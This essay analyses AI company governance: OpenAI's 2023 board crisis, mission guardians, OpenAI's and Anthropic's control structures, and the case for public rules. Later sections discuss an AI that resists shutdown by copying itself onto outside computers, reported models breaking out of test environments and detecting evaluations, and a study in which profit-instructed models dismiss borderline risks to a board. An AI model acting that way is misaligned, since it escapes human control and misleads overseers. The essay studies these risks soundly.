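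The witnesses were not neutral. Murati now runs a rival AI company, and McCauley and Toner lost their seats when Altman came back. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, was paid $1,500 an hour to testify for Musk's side and based his opinion on facts that Musk's lawyer asked him to assume. But who paid him does not affect his argument that a board cannot accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and falsely saying that none was needed, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

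That seems right, because directors do not test models themselves. They learn about dangers from managers, and if they cannot believe the chief executive, they cannot judge whether any release is safe. The evidence favours distrust as the immediate cause, but distrust was also a safety problem for a board with this job, which brings the two readings closer together.

The employees overrode the board's judgment about Sam Altman's honesty, which the directors had barely explained to them. Many employees had worked with Altman for years and may have thought the directors were wrong. The directors were not trying to stop a specific dangerous project. If they had been, and the staff had forced them to let it go ahead, the crisis would be direct evidence that a committed board cannot contain an existential risk.

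### Whether OpenAI drifted

The Harvard chapter describes the crisis as drift led by superstakeholders, but presents this only as speculation. Employees certainly had a financial motive to want Altman back. They had been expecting a chance to sell shares, and after his dismissal outside investors were pulling out of such deals and considering valuing the company's equity at zero. When the sale closed in February 2024, it valued OpenAI at $80 billion, about 2.8 times the previous year's figure. Altman's return was probably worth millions of dollars to some employees.

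Employees could also have signed out of loyalty to Altman, anger at an unexplained decision, or a sincere belief that he was best for the mission. Sutskever's conduct also counts against a purely financial account. He helped to start the process that removed Altman, even though as a senior employee he presumably had a good deal to lose in 2023. In 2026 he estimated that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion. A comparison of employees with many shares and employees with few would be better evidence, but nobody seems to have published one.

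The letter may also have worked rather like the takeover bid. An employee might have privately hoped the board would win but expected nearly everyone else to leave. If she stayed, she would hold worthless shares in an organisation that could no longer do research, and her own signature would hardly affect the result. Signing was therefore the sensible choice whatever she thought of Altman. If many employees reasoned this way, fewer of them opposed the board than the 670 who signed.

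Changes after the crisis fit the idea of drift better than the crisis itself does. Campbell testified that OpenAI had become more focused on commercial products during her time there, and that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. In 2024 the company dissolved two teams that worked on long-term risks. One worked on keeping AI under human control, and the other, which was Campbell's, worked on preparing for general AI. According to The Mendocino Voice, she told the court that OpenAI would struggle to fulfil its mission without such work. When the company converted in 2025, it dropped its profit caps, although the nonprofit can still appoint and remove every director of the business.

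OpenAI's defenders do not see this as abandoning the mission. Its lawyer put the value of the nonprofit's stake at $200 billion and asked Schizer whether lack of money prevented OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer replied that it could have had more if the board had done its job. Sutskever told the court, "The mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure." That is fair, since a structure is only a means, but it is less convincing about the safety teams, because a company can raise money without giving up research on long-term risks. Campbell accepted that commercial products needed huge amounts of computing power but thought the mission might not.

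The crisis also cannot have caused everything that came after it. OpenAI had been adding commercial elements since 2019, and Microsoft's $10 billion investment came ten months before the dismissal. OpenAI needed ever more computing power and might have changed in the same way even if the board had never acted.

The directors might also have won if they had acted more carefully. WilmerHale found that they had rushed, had given no notice to the people whose support they needed, and had not let Altman respond to their concerns. They did not expect to destabilise the company. If they had spoken to Microsoft first and given the staff examples of what they objected to, some of those 670 people might not have signed. We cannot separate the effects of a weak structure from those of poor execution on the basis of one case. Stokel-Walker (2026) noted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that people were still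 disputing what had driven the episode in November 2026.

Even so, better tactics would have helped the board only by winning over employees and Microsoft, neither of whom had a vote. The board had much less power in practice than its governing documents gave it, and that would have been true of a more skilful board too.

Employees do not always favor profit, as their open letter of July 2026 about slowing AI research showed. Employees who could force a board to reinstate a chief executive could also refuse to train a model, provided enough of them were willing to give up their shares at the same time.

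## Boards and trusts with the power to overrule investors

The OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 were mission guardians, meaning that investors had not chosen them and they could put the company's mission ahead of investors' returns. Their attempt to remove him failed, but OpenAI rebuilt its version of this arrangement in 2025, and Anthropic kept a different version when it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

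Under this design, investors supply the capital, but people with no personal stake in the profits choose some or all of the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. These guardians usually pick their own successors, so investors cannot gradually replace them as they retire. This deals with the takeover problem that Hart and Zingales described. A bidder who buys the shares does not gain control of the board, so directors have no reason to drop their commitments before a bid arrives.

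But guardians have little incentive to use this power well. They earn nothing by blocking a dangerous product and lose nothing by blocking a harmless one. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter therefore expect mistakes in both directions. They agree with the usual complaint that guardians will do too little, because founders, investors and employees with shares keep pressing them to put profit first. They also argue that guardians may do too much, which could hurt both investors and the guardians' own mission.

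### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

Since October 2025 OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation owns about 26% of the business, but it alone appoints the directors, and it can remove any of them and veto major transactions.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware both reviewed the conversion, and California's attorney general set conditions for not objecting. The resulting memorandum, described in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), preserves the Foundation's power over directors and gives the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to order changes to safety procedures. The committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds.

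That last power matters because it lets the committee act on a worry that no test captures, while thresholds cover only the dangers somebody has thought to measure. Fried and Reiter add that on safety and security matters the company's directors must ignore investors' interests, whereas an ordinary PBC's directors must weigh them against the public's. OpenAI made its promises to an attorney general, so someone outside the company has standing to complain if it breaks them.

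The weakness is that mostly the same people sit on both boards. According to Fried and Reiter, the Foundation has appointed all but one of its own directors to the company's board, so they mostly oversee themselves. The exception is Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and serves only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 the Foundation also appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who observes the company's board without a vote. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

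The Foundation itself has an interest in profit. If its stake is worth $130 billion, a product that raised the company's value by 10% would add $13 billion to what the Foundation could spend on medical research or AI safety. So even directors who wanted nothing for themselves would have a charitable reason to approve the product.

A release can also go ahead without the committee doing anything. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal advisory group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, and that decision stands unless the committee steps in to change it. Outsiders can rarely tell whether the committee has tried because, as Aprill points out, the law does not require companies like OpenAI to publish much about how they govern themselves.

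### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides control between a trust and the company's founders. It set out five classes of stock in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), two days before its shares began trading.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, co-founders and other investors | One per share, but together only 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
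| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of general votes, including on the directors whom the trust does not choose | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

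The public can buy only Class A shares. Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion of them at $83 each when the offering closed on 20 November, including 147 million extra shares for the underwriters, the banks that managed the sale. The buyers paid about $93.5 billion but got almost no power. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company itself warned that these shareholders' votes will usually not affect the result.

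The co-founders own about 240 million Class A shares each, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that stake. Afterwards they would own about 2% of Anthropic and still cast 50.1% of the general votes. If most of them cannot agree, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the public's Class A shares. The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three co-founders for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then split into three groups serving three-year terms, which makes it harder for an outsider to replace the directors quickly.

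Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses four of the company's seven directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* how they helped to design it in 2023. It is a purpose trust, so its trustees pursue a goal instead of looking after named beneficiaries, and that goal mirrors the company's. The trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. The company chose the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive.

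Anthropic's trustees can give advice and change directors, but under the company's prospectus they have no authority over daily management or strategy, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) therefore overstates their power in claiming that the trust can stop the company's decisions. Under the 2023 terms, the trustees can also request information, though Anthropic may withhold some, for example to protect customers' secrets. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the company must warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trustees could then ask their directors to prevent the action.

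Even the trust's majority on the board depends on keeping its seats filled. One of its four directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties, so he would have decided any vote that split the trust's three remaining directors from the other three.

In late October the trust also had an empty seat. Its four trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Christiano, one of the first five trustees, now helps to oversee OpenAI instead.

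Few people can hold the trustees to their purpose. Morley and colleagues write that the company can enforce the trust in court, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned enough shares for long enough. Neither has an obvious reason to sue trustees for being too lenient with the company. Under these terms, a member of the public who thought the trust had ignored a danger could not sue.

### The Ben & Jerry's precedent

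Fried and Reiter know of only one earlier company where self-appointed guardians could overrule investors. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that independent directors, who would choose their own successors, could override it to protect the brand's integrity and its "social mission". The two sides settled their disputes in private for about twenty years.

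In July 2021 the independent directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the business that sold its ice cream in Israel. They considered those sales inconsistent with their mission. Opponents organised boycotts of their own, several US states sold their investments in Unilever, and an activist investor intervened. The directors and Unilever fought several lawsuits. Unilever's chief executive resigned, and the group lost billions in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth.

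The directors also failed to get what they wanted. In 2022 Unilever overrode them and gave the Israeli business everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls. Three years later Unilever spun off its ice cream businesses, so the guardians can no longer impose such costs on it. Fried and Reiter use the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the danger that guardians will harm investors and achieve the opposite of their mission. They count the 2023 crisis at OpenAI as the second case, because investors nearly lost everything and some of the people reportedly most concerned about safety later left to found competitors.

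Two cases are limited evidence, and both are hard to interpret. Unilever is large enough to lose billions in market value for several reasons at once. At OpenAI, the evidence suggests that the board dismissed Altman more because it distrusted him than because it planned to slow the company down. The twenty quiet years at Ben & Jerry's also deserve some weight. Guardians who privately persuade a company to change its plans leave no public record, so a list of famous disputes will make guardians look worse than they are.

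In 2022 the guardians lost even though they had a right to protect the mission, because Unilever owned the business and found a way around them. An AI company's investors and managers would have far more money at stake than Unilever did, so they would have more reason to look for a way around its guardians.

### The investors' "kill switch"

Fried and Reiter think Anthropic is much less likely than OpenAI to suffer a crisis of this kind, mainly because its stockholders can get rid of the guardians. Anthropic announced in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The supermajority needed would grow as the trust gained power. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch" that lets a supermajority end the trust and remove the directors it appointed. They expect it to deter trustees from doing too much, and they expect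 any company that installs guardians in future to copy it.

The switch makes sense if the main danger is a reckless trustee, but much less sense if the main danger is existential. Investors will want to use it when a refusal costs them a lot, and a correct refusal can cost them as much as a mistaken one.

At the offering price, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.4 trillion. Suppose an investor who owns 1% of it would have to spend $20 million on a campaign to end the trust. If the trust's directors insist on a precaution that costs the company $500 million, her share of the cost is $5 million, which is less than she would spend on the campaign. If they block a product that would have raised the company's value by 10%, she loses $1.4 billion and has good reason to campaign. The trust is therefore secure as long as its directors insist only on cheap precautions, which a profit-minded board might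 have accepted anyway.

Trustees can foresee this. If the switch deters them from a refusal that would cost $140 billion, it does so whether the refusal is foolish or wise. Nobody would ever have to hold a vote, because the trustees could choose directors who would never let a dispute go that far. From outside, the arrangement would seem to be working well.

Fried and Reiter still have a strong case, because trustees make mistakes, and investors might not have given Anthropic so much money without a remedy. Small investors would also have reason to keep the trust, since ending it would risk their lives for very little money. But each share counts equally, so a fund with a million shares outvotes thousands of small savers. A high threshold would help, because if ending the trust took 80% of the votes, holders of just over 20% could save it.

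Delay might be a better compromise. If a vote to end the trust took effect only after a year, investors could still remove bad trustees but could not quickly reverse a particular refusal. Investors would dislike this because a year is a long time to fall behind in AI, and they might pay less for the shares.

Outside investors may also no longer be the ones who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as giving that power to the founders and employees together. Employees vote through their Class E shares, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has given formal voting power to the same kind of alliance between chief executive and staff that defeated OpenAI's board informally in 2023. The employees could also use their votes to protect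 the trust from the founders. Their choice would depend largely on which side they thought was right about the danger.

### Checks that wait for the wrong event

Fried and Reiter worry that OpenAI's guardians have too much freedom. Goldblatt instead argues in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* that the structure creates real friction but responds to the wrong events.

Delaware designed the public benefit corporation (PBC) for profit-seeking companies that wanted to add a public purpose, so the law protects directors who give up some profit for that purpose. OpenAI, by contrast, already had a mission and used the form to make profit legitimate. Goldblatt concludes that the same protection now covers directors who give up some of the mission for profit. He also thinks that exempting directors from damages for carelessness shields the decisions a mission-led company most needs to police. He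 sees no benchmark for testing how directors balance profit against a mission as diffuse as OpenAI's.

The rule that directors must ignore investors on safety and security partly addresses his objection, since directors should not be balancing anything on those subjects. But the rule only helps if somebody recognises that a decision is about safety. Suppose a company gives each new model twelve weeks of testing and cuts that by 2% a month to keep up with a rival. After three years, less than six weeks would remain, even though no director had changed, no major transaction had taken place, and each cut had looked like ordinary scheduling. Goldblatt lists sustained commercial pressure of this kind among the risks that even a stricter PBC law would not address.

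A check on releases would have missed the danger behind the Medicare breach of June 2026, because the agent responsible was internal and could do harm without OpenAI releasing anything. The committee's authority over safety procedures probably covers internal agents, but somebody would have to bring a problem with one to the committee.

Goldblatt also lists the risk that executives will bypass governance by acting alone and the risk that governments will compel a company to do what its guardians oppose.

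### How the companies met the Pentagon's demands

Goldblatt tests his argument on a February 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. The Trump administration wanted the company to remove guardrails from its models. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that Anthropic had sought assurances that the government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

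OpenAI had the most elaborate mission governance in the industry, but Goldblatt writes that it did not visibly resist the government's demands. Anthropic had a less elaborate structure but a leader who was willing to risk the company's survival. Goldblatt attributes the difference to the leaders' conviction, not to either company's corporate form.

This is plausible, though one dispute between two companies cannot prove it. OpenAI may have objected in private, or its leaders may have seen nothing wrong with the demands, in which case no structure would have made them resist. Anthropic's structure may also have helped in a way that is hard to see, by letting Amodei accept a large commercial loss knowing that ordinary investors could not easily replace the board and have it overrule him.

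If conviction is what counts, a company's safety depends on who leads it. Anthropic's founders have made themselves very hard to remove, so they can act on their convictions even when investors object. They would be equally protected if they were convinced that a dangerous release was justified. Amodei's refusal of a government's demand was also a different test from giving up one of his own company's products, because most people find it easier to judge somebody else's plans unacceptable than their own.

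Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, doubts that either structure or conviction changes much. She compares Google, an ordinary for-profit corporation, with OpenAI and Anthropic. All three claim to serve humanity, but she finds that they resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest." She attributes this to the cost of AI, which forces companies to keep raising money whatever their charters require. Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

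Lévesque's finding is a reasonable description of how these companies usually behave, but the word "any" goes too far. There is at least one important exception, Anthropic's refusal in February, which put its business at risk. Anthropic also needs investors less than it did. By Mowshowitz's count, it had $131 billion on hand in October, before it sold shares to the public. But it had also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, which it can pay for only by selling a great deal of AI or raising more money.

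### What guardians know, and what profit caps change

Weiss points out in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that board members or trustees may make bad decisions even if they are brave and nobody can remove them. Companies can behave unsafely because managers put something else ahead of safety, which is a conflict of interest, or because they fail to recognise a danger, which is a lack of competence. Outsiders without shares help with the first problem but may make the second worse, since they know less about the technology than the founders do.

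Weiss also doubts that guardians' formal powers matter much when someone else controls the money, computers or knowledge a start-up needs, as OpenAI's board discovered in 2023.

Guardians' limited technical knowledge is a real problem, but they do not have to understand a model as well as its makers do. A judge can decide a medical case without being a surgeon, provided that experts from both sides testify. Guardians are in a worse position than the judge if the only expert they hear works for the chief executive. Anthropic has agreed to host embedded evaluators, and if these evaluators reported directly to the trustees as well as to management, the trustees would have a second source of information.

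Limiting what investors can earn is another way to reduce the pressure on guardians. OpenAI tried this until 2025, but Weiss doubts that it works, partly because many investors in AI companies are large technology firms that want early access to new products or a customer for their own services. Suppose one of them invests $1 billion, with its return capped at $10 billion, and also sells the start-up $3 billion of computing every year. The cap doesn't apply to the computing sales, so the investor still wants the start-up to grow as fast as possible.

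The other reason is that a cap makes investors less willing to take financial risks, which can work against safety. For example, a company might be worth $10 billion to owners who can receive at most $12 billion. Delaying a product to make it safer would leave the company worth either $7 billion or $16 billion, with equal probability. Without the cap, the company would be worth $11.5 billion on average after the delay, so the owners would support it. With the cap, they would receive only $12 billion in the better outcome, which lowers their average to $9.5 billion, so they would oppose the delay.

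Profit caps can also encourage caution. Owners who have already reached their cap have no financial reason to want a reckless project that would raise the company's value by another 10%. But a cap has this effect only once the company is valuable enough for its owners to reach it, and OpenAI gave up its caps before that happened.

### A profitable release with a 1% risk of extinction

The project described earlier, which will probably raise a company's value by 10% but has a 1% chance of killing everyone, could be the release of a new model. Nobody would know the exact risk. Probably a safety team would report a worrying test result, some of its members would put the risk near 1%, and the chief executive would think it was far lower.

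| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who would know? | The internal advisory group and the chief executive, then the safety committee if somebody told it | Managers, then the board's own safety and risk committee, then the trustees if they asked |
| Who could act? | The safety committee could halt the release, and the Foundation could replace the company's directors | A majority of the board could stop it, and the trust could replace four of the seven directors |
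| Who could undo the decision? | Probably the Foundation's board, most of whose members also sit on the company's board | A supermajority of stockholders, or perhaps the founders and employees together |

OpenAI has the more direct way to stop a release. Its committee can halt one on its own judgment, and investors cannot vote to reverse the decision. But the committee must first learn of the test result, and it depends on the company for most of its information. OpenAI's directors complained in 2023 that they could not trust what the chief executive told them. If the committee did halt the release, staff and business partners could threaten to leave, as they did in 2023, and the Foundation's directors would have to decide whether to support a committee that was costing their own charity $13 billion.

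Anthropic's trustees would need to take more steps. They would have to learn of the danger, persuade or replace the directors they had chosen, and then rely on the directors to overrule the chief executive. The decision might never reach the board. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

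If it did reach the board and the other three directors favoured the release, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote against the release to stop it. If each independently had an 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all four would is 41%. If one of the other three also had an 80% chance of voting against it, four votes out of five would be enough, and the chance would rise to 74%. With one of the trust's seats empty, as in October, its directors could not stop the release without a vote from at least one of the others.

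The founders could cancel the release themselves, and their conduct in February suggests they might accept a heavy loss to do so. The company would need the trustees if the founders were confident and wrong. The trustees would then have to overrule the people who know the model best, probably on the word of a few worried employees.

Even guardians who accepted the 1% figure might allow the release. If they believed a less careful rival would release a similar model within months, at a risk of 2%, they might think blocking their own company's model would make the world less safe. Managers face the same argument, and guardians are no better placed to judge it, because much of what they know about the rival will come from the company they oversee.

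## Control over a system that may not be stoppable, and the case for public rules

Tallarita's last reason for doubting corporate governance is that a model might not stop when the company turns off its computers. Guardians who want to cancel a dangerous release may have to overrule managers, staff and investors, but they can normally assume that a shutdown will work. Tallarita bases his argument on an economic theory of what it means to control an asset.

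### Why somebody needs the last word

Suppose a carmaker orders doors from a factory for ten years. The contract can specify the price, the number of doors and the thickness of the steel. It probably won't cover what to do if the paint makes the neighbours ill, because nobody thought of that when it was drafted. Nearly every long contract has gaps like this, and economists call such contracts incomplete.

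When something happens that no contract or rule foresaw, someone still has to decide what to do with an asset. The right to make that decision is called a residual control right, and it normally belongs to the asset's owner. The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed this idea from the 1980s onwards, mainly to explain who should own what. For example, the manager of a factory that makes doors for a carmaker might be able to spend $3 million of her own money on a faster method that saves $5 million. If the carmaker owns the factory, it can threaten to replace her unless she hands over half the savings. She would keep only $2.5 million, less than the $3 million she would spend, so she doesn't invest. If she owns the factory, she can threaten to make doors for someone else, so she keeps perhaps $4 million and invests.

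Shareholders can't write instructions for every event, so they leave unforeseen decisions to a board. In his review for Jotwell, Matteo Gatti explains that this usually works well for them because pay and market pressure already push managers towards share value. Investors can therefore give a board wide discretion and expect it to decide roughly as they would. Gatti doubts that anyone knows how to align managers with a social goal in the same way.

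Control rights also make it safer to try things, because the owner can stop whatever turns out to be harmful. Suppose a new process would earn the factory $10 million a year for ten years, but has a 10% chance of poisoning a river and doing $120 million of damage a year. If the owner would notice the poisoning within a month and shut the process down, the expected damage is $1 million, against expected earnings of about $90 million, so society can expect a large gain from trying it. If nobody could shut it down for ten years, the expected damage would be $120 million, against earnings of $100 million, and society could expect a loss.

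### When the asset stops obeying

Tallarita summarised his article as "five lessons — and one dire warning", and the warning concerns residual control. Grossman, Hart and Moore asked who should have the right to make decisions about an asset, and assumed that the asset would do what its owner decided. Tallarita asks, in a line that Jotwell quotes, "what happens if the AI becomes uncontrollable?" The directors would keep all their legal rights, but the system might keep running even if they voted unanimously to switch it off.

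In 2023, OpenAI's directors lost control because the staff threatened to leave. With a system that may not be stoppable, the directors, staff and investors could all agree and still fail to control it, so choosing better guardians or giving them more votes would not help. This is the only reason for doubting corporate governance that would apply even to a perfectly governed company.

Unlike a factory press, an AI agent with a task might have a reason to keep running, because it cannot finish the task after someone switches it off. If it could reach the internet, it might copy itself onto computers that the company doesn't own. Suppose it made 20 copies, and engineers had an independent 95% chance of finding each one. They would have only a 36% chance of finding all 20.

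Some early signs of trouble already exist. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), announcing a bill in November, says that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Tallarita's warning is about a system that can survive a determined attempt to shut it down. That would take more than the ability to break into other companies' computers, but this is one of the skills such a system would need.

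Legislators have begun to consider that a company could lose the ability to shut down its own AI system. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) announced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. This would help against neglect, for example if a company connected an agent to so many services that nobody knew how to disconnect it, but less against a system that could anticipate a shutdown and work around it.

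### How early a board could act

According to Board Agenda, Tallarita argues that if AI becomes uncontrollable, it will be too late for a safety-minded board to "pull the plug". This assumes that the board will not act in time, but a board can refuse to train a model, to let staff use it inside the company, or to release it. Before training, the model is only a plan, and the directors control it as fully as they would a factory.

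The premise is plausible because directors have the most control over a model before it is trained, when they can only guess what it will be able to do. Testing tells them more, but tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose one planned model in 100 would become uncontrollable, and a test catches 80% of those but also flags about 10% of the harmless ones. A flagged model would then have only about a 7.5% chance of being dangerous. A board that cancelled every flagged model would cancel about twelve harmless models for each dangerous one. That could easily be worth it, given the stakes, but a chief executive who said an alarm was probably false would be right. About one in 450 of the models that passed would still be dangerous.

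A model can also become more capable after it passes. *Position* (2026), a paper by Arthur Goemans, Dan Altman and colleagues from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes several ways this happens without any change to the model itself. Users can let it spend more computing power on each answer. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 was generally weaker than Gemini 3 but outperformed it on several well-known tests by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. Users can also connect a model to tools and other software. Google DeepMind did this with Big Sleep, the first language-model agent to discover an unknown software vulnerability. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex hacking system around Anthropic's Claude Code.

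A developer cannot foresee all such uses. Goemans and colleagues still want testing before release, and they acknowledge that improvements in the models themselves may continue to matter most. In that case a board could learn most of what it needs from early tests, but otherwise approving a release means approving some abilities that nobody has seen. Models also increasingly detect when people are testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

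### What directors hear

Most directors work part-time. Suppose a company has seven directors who each give it 300 hours a year. If 100 employees work full-time on safety, at 2,000 hours each, the board has about 1% as much time as they do. The directors will inevitably see summaries written by somebody else.

Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, describes how this goes wrong in ordinary companies. *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (Strine, 2025) reports that on 65% of the boards of companies in the S&P 500, a list of large US companies, the chief executive is the only director who is not independent. That leaves few directors with recent experience in the industry. Successful people also dislike admitting that they haven't understood something. Newer directors assume that the older ones know the answer, and the older ones don't want to reveal their own ignorance.

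Strine's example is Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron claimed to have protected itself against losses through separate entities that would pay if its share price fell. But it had funded them almost entirely with its own shares, so the same fall would leave them short of money when they had to pay. Strine thinks the directors, most of them respectable people, would have seen the problem if they had asked management to explain the arrangement step by step.

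He wants boards to do the same with AI. Directors should see the system working, ask how it makes money, and have a specialised committee oversee the industry's particular risks instead of leaving everything to the audit committee. OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety committees. But patient questions will achieve less at AI companies than they could have at Enron, where somebody understood the scheme. Nobody can yet fully explain why a large AI model behaves as it does, so a director may get an honest answer from the best-informed person in the company and still not know whether the model is safe.

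Tallarita worries about directors' assumptions as well as their knowledge. He uses "cognitive distance" to mean the gap between how AI developers and outsiders see the risks. According to Board Agenda, he thinks the board that dismissed Altman may have had too little cognitive distance because it included so many AI experts. He thinks the mainstream business people who came next may have had too little as well. He wants AI companies to seek more distance than other companies do, and to reward directors for putting in time and for open-minded discussion.

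His two requests depend on each other. A historian or a public health official might question something that every engineer at the company assumes, but would need much longer to understand the answer. An outsider who attends a few meetings a year may be detached enough to question the company's assumptions but not know which ones to question.

Directors also depend on what the chief executive chooses to tell them, and AI may reduce how much she shares. Ferreira and Li (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, model a chief executive who faces problems she may be unable to solve. She can ask the board for help, but asking suggests that she lacks ability, which makes the board more likely to replace her. Shareholders therefore do best with a board that is somewhat too forgiving, because she would be less willing to ask a stricter board for help.

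AI gives the chief executive a private adviser. In a simplified version, suppose that solving a problem is worth 100 to her, the board can certainly solve it, and the added danger of being dismissed reduces that value by 60. She asks the board because she still gains 40. Now suppose she has an AI system that solves half of such problems, and she has time to try only one source of help. Using the AI is worth 50 to her, so she chooses it and doesn't tell the board about the problem. To change her mind, shareholders would have to make the board so forgiving that the danger of asking reduced the value by less than 50. In the full model, companies do respond by choosing friendlier boards that watch the chief executive less closely. The effect is smaller if directors also use AI, but reversing it would require AI that helped them much more than it helped her.

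The model is theoretical and concerns business problems, not dangerous ones. But a chief executive has a similar reason to ask an AI system what a worrying test result means before telling directors who might cancel the project. Ferreira and Li also assume that shareholders choose how strict the board is. Shareholders can't do that at OpenAI, where a nonprofit appoints the directors, or for most of the board seats at Anthropic. Those boards can stay strict, but if the model is right, their chief executives will then tell them less.

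### A profit instruction in the reporting line

Companies may also use AI to decide which warnings reach the board. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested what happens when such a system has an ordinary business goal. Eight language models acted as a financial assistant at an invented maker of cleaning products, reporting to the finance chief and the board. Each model read one document with an ambiguous warning. In one, workplace injuries had risen from one to two to four over three quarters. In another, the night shift had far more near-accidents than the other shifts. In the third, a bathroom cleaner's eye-irritation score was on the boundary between two legal categories. In every document, a company expert gave a reassuring explanation.

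He tested every model with three versions of the instructions. The first stated no goal. The second added a short paragraph that made profitability the "primary objective" and told the models not to raise routine matters or miss important ones, but did not tell them to play down risks. The third explained the consequences of both mistakes. The three documents, three versions of the instructions and eight models made 72 combinations, and So ran each one 50 times, for a total of 3,600 trials.

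| | No stated goal | Profit goal | Profit goal with costs on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended telling the board | 74.4% | 60.5% | 66.0% |
| Change in judgments that dismissed the risk | – | +6.8 points | +5.4 points |

The models mentioned the danger in more than 99% of trials, so they had not overlooked it. When given the profit goal, they used financial arguments more often to dismiss the danger (36.1% of trials, up from 24.2%) and less often to support raising it (46.1%, down from 56.0%). They also rated the same facts as less severe.

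Milder wording did not solve the problem. In a follow-up with four models, an instruction to use "sound business judgment" increased dismissive judgments by 7.2 points, and one to maximise growth increased them by 9.7. An instruction to put safety first changed them by only 0.6 points. The study concludes that the models were not simply obeying, because then the safety instruction should have made them more cautious. But that instruction may have had little effect because the models were already giving safety as much weight as they ever would.

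The effect was limited to borderline cases, and every model raised obvious dangers whatever its instructions. The effect also varied widely between models. OpenAI's o4-mini became 20.7 points more dismissive, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model hardly changed. In a small further test, the effect on o4-mini fell to about 3 points when it reasoned for longer. None of the eight models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the exact figures may not apply to the systems companies use now.

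Borderline cases are still the ones for which a board most needs good information, and small losses add up when a warning goes through several reviewers. Suppose it has to pass three AI reviewers in turn, and each independently passes it on as often as So's models did. The warning would reach the board 41% of the time without the profit goal and 22% of the time with it. A company could avoid much of this by testing its reviewers for the bias and letting safety staff write to directors directly, but someone would first have to suspect the problem.

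### What public rules can do that a board cannot

Directors may be badly informed, under pressure or too late to act. Governments are the obvious alternative, and Tallarita thinks they must take over. A law can bind every competitor. In the earlier example of two evenly matched companies, both would race if losing safely were worth half as much as winning. Each could then expect about 0.64 of the prize, compared with 0.75 if neither raced. A penalty for racing worth just under a tenth of the prize would make each company better off holding back, whatever its rival did. If regulators caught only half the violations, the penalty would have to be twice as large.

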